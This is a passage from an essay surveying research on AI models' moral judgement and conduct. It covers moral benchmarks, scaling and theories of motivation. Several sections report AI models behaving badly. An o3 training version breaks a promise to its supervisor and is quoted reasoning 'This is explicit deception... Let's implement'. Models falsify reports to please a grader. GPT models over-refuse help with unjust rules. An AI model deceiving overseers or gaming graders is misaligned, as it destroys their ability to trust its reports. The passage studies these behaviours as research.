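Differences in the models and the measurements could explain why the two results seem to conflict. Three of the four models that Shaw and colleagues tested with stories had only three or four billion connections, and the hit-and-run questions required an immediate answer of no more than three tokens (roughly, words). The eight newer models could reason at length. Shaw and colleagues also measured verdicts, while Kilov, Guyot and colleagues measured lists of features. A model could list the same features every time and still weigh them differently after reading about a foul smell.

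The favourable result has a further gap. As Kilov, Guyot and colleagues say, a model that gave the same generic list for every case would pass perfectly. They compared cluttered cases with unrelated ones, so it is unclear whether their measure would detect a small change that matters. If a surgeon operates with the patient's consent in one story and without it in another, most of the other features stay the same, and the two lists might look very similar even if the model had noticed the difference. A better version of the test would include such pairs.

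Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios and found that models' ratings then resembled people's significantly less. The size of the drop varied between models. In such cases, a model may have either reacted to a change that people rightly ignored or missed one that rightly affected their ratings.

Models can err by failing to react to morally relevant differences. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay by the philosopher Seth Lazar on his laboratory's work, describes an experiment that shows this. Users asked models for help getting around a rule. In some cases the rule was unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and in others the model had good reason to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused nearly as often when the rule was bad as when they had good reason to refuse, while Grok helped in most cases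 of both kinds. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the two better. Because the GPT models' answers were stable, they would have scored well on a test that measured only stability.

### Whose morality to test for

Haas and her co-authors suggest that the world may need a "global initiative" to develop tests for particular cultures. Existing tests are fairly parochial. About 83% of the experts behind MoReBench came from the United States, Britain and Canada. A companion test asks models to reason within one of five ethical theories, all of them Western. Models scored highest with Kant's ethics and Bentham's utilitarianism, at about 65%, and scored 58% with Aristotelian virtue ethics.

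Researchers can try to avoid the problem by testing only whether irrelevant changes leave a model's answer unchanged. This has limited value because cultures also disagree about what is irrelevant. For example, most people think a lie is no worse on a Saturday than on a Sunday, but an observant Jew thinks it matters a great deal whether a shopkeeper opens his shop on Saturday or Sunday.

Another option is to write a test for one tradition. Graham and Noble (2026) evaluated 46 models from a Christian standpoint in *Benchmark Chrétien de l’IA 2026* and found that the models' ethics scores changed significantly when a question specified "according to Christianity". The models could evidently adopt a perspective on request. Without such a request, they fall back on pluralism, which Graham and Noble consider unhelpful for basic ethical questions. A tester from another tradition might consider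 the same response tactful.

Models' ability to adopt many perspectives makes their moral competence harder to identify. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* explains that they can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints instead of a stable one of their own. A lecturer in comparative religion can also speak from several traditions, but she has her own views about how to treat her students. A tester would want to know whether a model has moral views of its own when nobody has told it which tradition to follow.

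*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes to measure the structure of a model's judgements before anyone decides which values it ought to have. This avoids choosing one culture's values, but only because it doesn't measure whether the judgements are appropriate. A man from a feuding clan could have well-organised views about whom he must kill. If competence means giving morally *appropriate* answers for the right reasons, somebody still has to decide which answers are appropriate.

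Lazar accepts any answer that is well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range. That suits questions on which decent people disagree, though what is acceptable may differ between Yasawa and Los Angeles.

### Whether moral scores rise with general ability

If moral judgement needs only general capacities, one might expect more capable models to do better on moral tests, and some evidence supports this. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Kazuhiro Takemoto found that larger models came closer to the preferences of Moral Machine players. The rank correlation between size and distance from those preferences was −0.73, and size accounted for about half of the variation. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer, especially if they were small. Kasat and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between size and Kohlberg stage, though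 the benefit shrank above about 70 billion parameters.

Chiu and colleagues found almost no relationship between MoReBench scores and four popular measures of mathematics, coding, general reasoning and how much users like a model, with correlations between −0.245 and 0.216. Bigger models didn't do better within a family either. The smallest model scored highest in three families and the middle one in two.

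The results differ partly because the two kinds of study measure different things. Takemoto measured agreement with the average player of a game, and a larger model may have learned more about what people prefer. MoReBench measures how many expected points appear in a model's thinking trace. Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models score higher because they have to write out each step, while larger ones do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

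They also calculated a score that corrects for length:

corrected score = score × 1,000 / length in characters

Suppose a small model writes 8,000 characters and scores 64, while a large one writes 4,000 and scores 56. The small model is ahead, but after correcting for length it has 8 points per 1,000 characters and the large model has 14. When Chiu and colleagues applied the formula to real models, the largest came first in four of five families. This shows how much length matters, but the corrected score favors short answers, so a model that wrote one sensible sentence could beat a careful three-page analysis.

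General ability usually correlates less strongly with moral reasoning when the models compared are similar in ability. Takemoto's models had between 0.27 billion and about a trillion parameters, while Chiu and colleagues compared 14 fairly recent models, all good at reasoning. With only 14 models, an observed correlation of 0.2 is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The data therefore don't show that general ability is irrelevant to moral reasoning.

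How developers train a model may matter more than its size. On the essays that Zhu and Lazar marked by the original criteria, small models from 2023 and 2024 scored in the fifties. But Qwen 3.5 9B, a newer model of similar size, scored 72 on the full set of public dilemmas, slightly above GPT-5.4.

A strong correlation between general capability and moral performance would fit May's proposal, but it would fit imitation just as well, because larger models are better at imitating everything. A weak correlation wouldn't refute the proposal. May says that certain capacities would be enough for an android living among other social creatures, which doesn't imply that more of them would keep improving its morals. Similarly, learning to read takes some intelligence, but more intelligence doesn't necessarily make someone a better reader of novels. And if concern for others has to come from the android's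 goals, extra intelligence might not supply it. In *HarvestBench* (2026), a game in which AI agents can pay to avoid killing animals, models that did more thinking were not more merciful.

A model's size is also a poor measure of May's three capacities. Researchers could measure them directly by testing whether a model can predict what a mistaken person will do, foresee the results of a plan and apply an unfamiliar rule in a board game. They could then give models the same amount of moral instruction and see whether those that improve at these non-moral tasks also improve at judging new moral cases. If they didn't, that would be stronger evidence against the android proposal than any MoReBench correlation could provide.

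### Lazar's more favourable view

Lazar thinks the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. He distinguishes *analytical* competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, from *practical* competence, which is acting on them. He also distinguishes *local* competence, which is reasoning well about one case, from *global* competence, which is making judgements that fit together across many. In his view, local analytical competence is "either solved or solvable", at least for cases described in text.

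His evidence comes mostly from his own laboratory. He co-wrote the analysis of MoReBench and the favourable study of distractions. But he also co-wrote the 2025 study in which several models did worse than lay people, so he has not looked only for favourable results. He also has a fair point about progress. Until about 2022, he thought it fanciful to expect any moral competence from an AI system, but his first conversations with ChatGPT persuaded him to start testing for it.

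Lazar is less confident about global competence. His laboratory tested it with "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the last. One ladder might run from saving a single tree to saving a large forest. The researchers repeatedly made a model choose between each rung and another good thing, such as a free holiday for a colleague. If the model chose saving three trees over the holiday more often than it chose saving thirty, its preferences were inconsistent. With 100 ladders, 30 alternatives and 20 repetitions, each model had to make 420,000 choices.

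The models put the rungs in the right order about 97% of the time, but the best of them scored only 70% to 80% for coherence when the rungs were compared with something else. They ranked thirty trees above three but didn't reliably apply that ranking in other comparisons, much as GPT-4o correctly identified that a shopper couldn't see the mould in her crisps but still misjudged her for paying. A model trained only to predict text scored 10%, so later training had made a large difference. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) proposes a related test of transitivity, in which a model that ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience should also rank honesty above obedience.

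Written cases may also make the models look more competent than they are, because whoever writes up a case removes most of the irrelevant detail. Lazar's group has therefore begun testing models on 190 first-person video clips, but he makes no definite claim yet about how well they do.

Lazar and May disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lazar's laboratory, MINT Research, observes that benchmarks reach different conclusions about models partly because they define moral competence differently. Lazar claims that models have local competence, meaning that they can analyse a case well on paper. May also requires that the relevant considerations produce the answer, and Lazar lists whether language models act for the right reasons as an open question. His results make models look much closer to identifying the relevant considerations than they did in 2025. His coherence scores are probably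 his most informative evidence on whether those considerations produce the answer, and they are also his least favourable results for the models.

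## Whether good moral judgement leads to good conduct

A man can be sure that he ought to visit his mother in hospital and still spend the evening in the pub. If asked what he should be doing, he would give the right answer for the right reasons, and he would do well on a test like MoReBench.

Moral competence requires appropriate outputs as well as the right reasons, so whether it includes good conduct depends on what counts as an output. A system that only gives advice produces answers, but an android in a shared house also acts, as does a language model that writes and runs software. If acts count as outputs, an agent that judges correctly but acts against its judgement lacks the part of moral competence that Lazar calls practical.

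### Judgement and motive

Hume thought that moral judgements move people to act and that reason alone never does. He concluded that moral judgements can't come from reason alone. To avoid this conclusion, a rationalist has to reject one of the premises, and which one they reject matters for the android.

Externalists reject the first premise. On their view, the man in the pub sincerely judges that he ought to go, but the judgement affects what he does only if he also has a suitable desire, such as wanting his mother to be happy or wanting to do the right thing. If they are right, an android would need such a desire as well as the ability to judge.

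Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement brings at least some motivation with it. The motivation may be weaker than a competing desire, and many internalists allow that severe depression can remove it. But if someone had never felt the slightest pull towards doing what he called his duty, they would say that he was only reporting what other people call a duty. A rationalist who takes this view has to reject Hume's premise that reasoning cannot produce new motives. May argues for something like this in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, where he holds that believing one ought to do something can give rise to a desire to do it. If that were true of androids too, good judgement would bring some inclination towards good conduct.

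The philosopher Michael Smith pointed out in the 1990s that when people's moral judgements change, their motives tend to change too. If a friend convinces a woman the day before an election that her party's main policy is unjust, she will normally become inclined to vote against the party. An externalist can explain this by saying that she wanted all along to do whatever was right. Smith thought this misdescribes good people, who care directly about those the policy would hurt.

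Nichols holds that representing a rule brings a general readiness to follow it. A guest who learns that people take off their shoes in this house usually takes hers off without asking what she would gain. This readiness isn't specific to morality, so it would suit May's android well. But Nichols is describing human beings, and a computer can store the whole of English criminal law without any tendency to obey it. An agent with a general readiness to follow rules would also be ready to follow the feuding clan's rules.

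### A conscience for game players

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) gave artificial agents moral knowledge from a separate source. They used 25 text adventure games, mostly from the 1980s, in which the player types commands such as "take lamp". A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' code and marking morally significant events. The games' scores are a poor moral guide. One game rewards the player for killing a lizard gruesomely, and another gives no reward for helping an old man. Of the actions that earned points in expert players' solutions, 17.2% were immoral.

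An agent trained on these scores estimates how much reward each command will eventually bring, a number called Q. Hendrycks and colleagues added a language model trained on everyday moral verdicts, which scored how immoral each command sounded. If the score passed a threshold, they reduced the estimate:

Q′ = Q − γ

They set the penalty, γ, at 10, enough to rule out nearly any command the language model flagged as immoral. Suppose stealing a purse has a Q of 6 and leaving it has a Q of 4. The agent would normally steal the purse, but the penalty reduces the Q of stealing to −4, so the agent leaves it.

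The researchers also tried subtracting half a point from the agent's reward after each immoral act, so that it could learn to avoid such acts. They tested each method with the language model's verdicts and with their own labels. In the table, immorality is the total severity of an agent's immoral acts towards others in one session, with each act scored from 1 to 3.

| Agent | Immorality | Share of the game completed |
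|---|---|---|
| Game score only | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| Language model's verdicts, penalty on reward | 2.15 | 3.7% |
| Language model's verdicts, penalty on choice | 1.90 | 3.6% |
| Researchers' labels, penalty on reward | 1.26 | 3.6% |
| Researchers' labels, penalty on choice | 0.13 | 3.5% |

The language model's moral judgements reduced the agents' immoral behaviour by up to 39% with almost no loss of progress, although none of the agents got far. This happened even though the model had modest moral knowledge and answered only 63.4% of a set of hard moral questions correctly.

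The last two agents had the same moral information, but one behaved about ten times better than the other, so how the information affected the agent's choices evidently mattered a great deal. With γ at 0, the language model would have produced the same verdicts and the agent would have ignored them. An externalist would largely expect this, with γ in the role of the desire to do right. An internalist could answer that the language model was only predicting people's verdicts, as Delphi does, so there was no sincere judgement to motivate the agent.

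Today's language models use one network both to judge and to act, but this doesn't guarantee that their conduct will match their judgements, since even their judgements don't always agree with each other. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that found "moral hypocrisy", meaning a gap between models' abstract principles and their judgements about concrete cases. For example, a model might rate loyalty as unimportant but harshly condemn a footballer who joins a rival club.

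"Hypocrisy" usually means failing to act on one's professed values, but this gap is between two kinds of judgement. Still, if a model's stated values predict its verdicts poorly, they are unlikely to predict its conduct well. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites the same study in warning that moral test results don't necessarily imply stable moral beliefs. It also describes research in which models adapted their moral justifications to the political identity mentioned in the prompt. Newer models may be more consistent.

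### Trolleys on a grid

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when they have been trained only to complete a task. It used 98 versions of the trolley problem, built on a grid. In one, a robot has to reach a green square while a trolley heads for five people, who will all die if the robot does nothing. The robot can pull a lever, which sends the trolley towards three other people, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills only the bystander. It typically gains 100 points for reaching the square, and loses one point per step and 100 if it gets hurt. People's deaths don't affect its score.

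Rosen and colleagues score the robot's conduct separately, using a ranked list of norms. Each norm gets a mark M between 0 and 1, and the higher norm counts for far more. With two norms and the settings in their example, the score is

(200 × M₁ + M₂) / 201

where M₁ is the mark for the higher norm. The table applies this formula to the three choices, with the two norms ranked each way.

| Choice | "Don't harm anyone by pushing" ranked first | "Minimise deaths" ranked first |
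|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, and five die | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever, and three die | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander, and one dies | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The score therefore measures how well an agent follows a ranking that someone else chose. Under the first ranking, a robot that lets five people die scores almost as high as one that reduces the deaths to three.

In 12 of the 14 combinations of scenario and ranking that Rosen and colleagues report, agents trained only on the task scored lower than agents that moved at random. A random agent presumably sometimes reaches the lever by chance, while a trained agent has learned that detours lower its score. In the classic switch dilemma, the trained agent scored 0.04 and the random one 0.30. An agent whose reward included a penalty for breaking the norms scored 0.94, but another method, meant to keep the same penalty below a limit during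 training, scored only 0.02. As in the adventure games, supplying moral information wasn't enough by itself.

These agents make no moral judgements, so they can't act against their own. But they show that learning to pursue a goal well can make an agent's conduct worse if the goal doesn't take other people into account.

### Promises and the grader

Developers train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that an automated grader scores. A model may learn to do what its developers intend or to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behaviour is the same in either case as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

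In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's model o3 from several stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They did not put this information in the prompt because a model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested.

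The models then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. Keeping their word meant failing the task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which is good moral performance, but its results when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing suggest that the promise itself had little influence on its conduct.

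Højmark and colleagues quote a transcript that they chose as a striking case. In it, the late version recalls that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and predicts that the grader's tests will fail if it admits that it can't do the task. It then writes, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement." The model has worked out what others want, predicted the result of each option and classified its act as a breach of a promise. These are roughly May's three capacities, and the model used them to decide how to deceive its supervisor.

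An internalist can point out that the model's output never describes the deception as *wrong*. The word "deception" often implies that an act is wrong, but a spy may use it with some pride to describe his own work. The transcript therefore doesn't refute internalism, but it does show that an agent can classify an act under a moral rule without following the rule.

One result slightly supports Nichols. The early version broke its promise less often after training on either set of documents, even the set that described a grader that rewarded finishing. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient. If so, being reminded of a norm changed the model's conduct even when it had reason to think that obeying would reduce its reward. After training on the same documents, the late version still broke its promise at close to its original rate.

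The pattern also appeared in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports, and in trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, while their preferences among the other three changed much less. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

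The effect doesn't seem to be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3 and found no effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The two training runs may have differed in length or in their tasks. The o3 results also come from versions that had no safety training, so they don't show how the released model would behave.

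### Why varied training might favour pleasing the grader

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. They hope these measurements will help researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. One idea worth testing this way is the proposal in an earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, that more varied training makes a model more likely to become reward-seeking.

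Varied training could plausibly favour reward-seeking over narrower habits. Suppose training consists of 1,000 tasks. If there are ten kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind gets about 100 chances to earn reward. If there are 500 kinds, it gets about two. Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader rewards, can help on all 1,000 tasks in either case. In the forum post's toy model, reward-seeking could come to dominate even if it was very unlikely at the start, provided the training was varied enough.

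Varied training might favour honesty and concern for users as well as reward-seeking, because all three are useful across many kinds of task. Reward-seeking has an advantage where the grader makes mistakes. If a grader gives a higher score to a confident false report than to an honest admission of failure in one task out of a hundred, an honest agent loses reward on that task and a reward-seeker doesn't. Accurate grading would remove this advantage, but it wouldn't favour honesty, because both agents would earn the same reward.

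Reward-seeking also makes good answers on moral tests harder to interpret, because a reward-seeking model that recognises a moral test will try to give the answers it thinks the test rewards. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which a model decides to side with users because it expects graders to reward that. A test of moral judgement may therefore be a poor guide to how a model acts when it thinks nobody is grading it.

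### Where the android's goals would come from

Theory of mind, outcome evaluation and rule categorisation can serve whatever goals an agent has. The late version of o3 used something like them to please a grader, and a con artist uses them to empty a pensioner's bank account. The agents in Vaid's experiments that copied their teammates' cheating had received clear instructions not to. May allows that his android would need goals, but he also needs to explain how it would acquire moral goals if the android is to act well.

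A rationalist can reply that learning shapes human goals too. Nobody is born wanting to repay a loan or keep a promise. A girl may first share her toys because her father praises her, and years later share her lunch because her friend is hungry. If a history of rewards doesn't make her concern any less real, it shouldn't disqualify the android's concern either. Reasoning can also change goals. For example, someone who learns how battery hens live may no longer want cheap eggs.

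The reply is right that a goal can be genuine even if training produced it, and there is some evidence that training can produce broad moral dispositions in machines. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI study in which reinforcement learning rewarded traits such as truthfulness and a willingness to accept correction. After they trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, in this way, it showed more of these traits in subject areas outside its training, did better on other alignment tests, and was harder to push into a bad character through prompts. Results for the other models were much weaker, which they attribute mainly to the quality of the training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

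These improvements don't yet show that the model values truthfulness for its own sake, because a model that had only learned that graders reward truthfulness might improve in the same way. Højmark and colleagues' method could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could train the model on documents in which graders now prefer flattering falsehoods but users still want the truth. If the model kept telling the truth, it would have learned more than what graders reward.

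The comparison with children is weaker on where learning starts. The girl who shares her lunch probably minded other people's distress somewhat before anyone praised her for sharing, and the facts about hens change the goals of someone who already dislikes suffering. The learner in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model also starts out attached to a caregiver. A rationalist who follows May can answer that believing battery farming is wrong may create a new desire without depending on an existing one. That may be true of people, but nobody has shown it for machines. Smith's observation about voters suggests a test. Researchers could persuade a model by argument that something it does is wrong, without changing its beliefs about the grader, and see whether it stops.

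Children also learn from many people with different standards, who deal with them for years. A boy who keeps his promises only when an adult is watching will probably lose his friends' trust, and he may find it easier to become reliable than to keep up the pretence with everyone. A single automated grader puts much less pressure on a model to be honest when it isn't being marked. May's android would live among other social creatures, so its position would be more like the boy's, which counts in favour of May's proposal. But this pressure works only while pretending is harder than being honest, and better theory of mind would make pretending easier.
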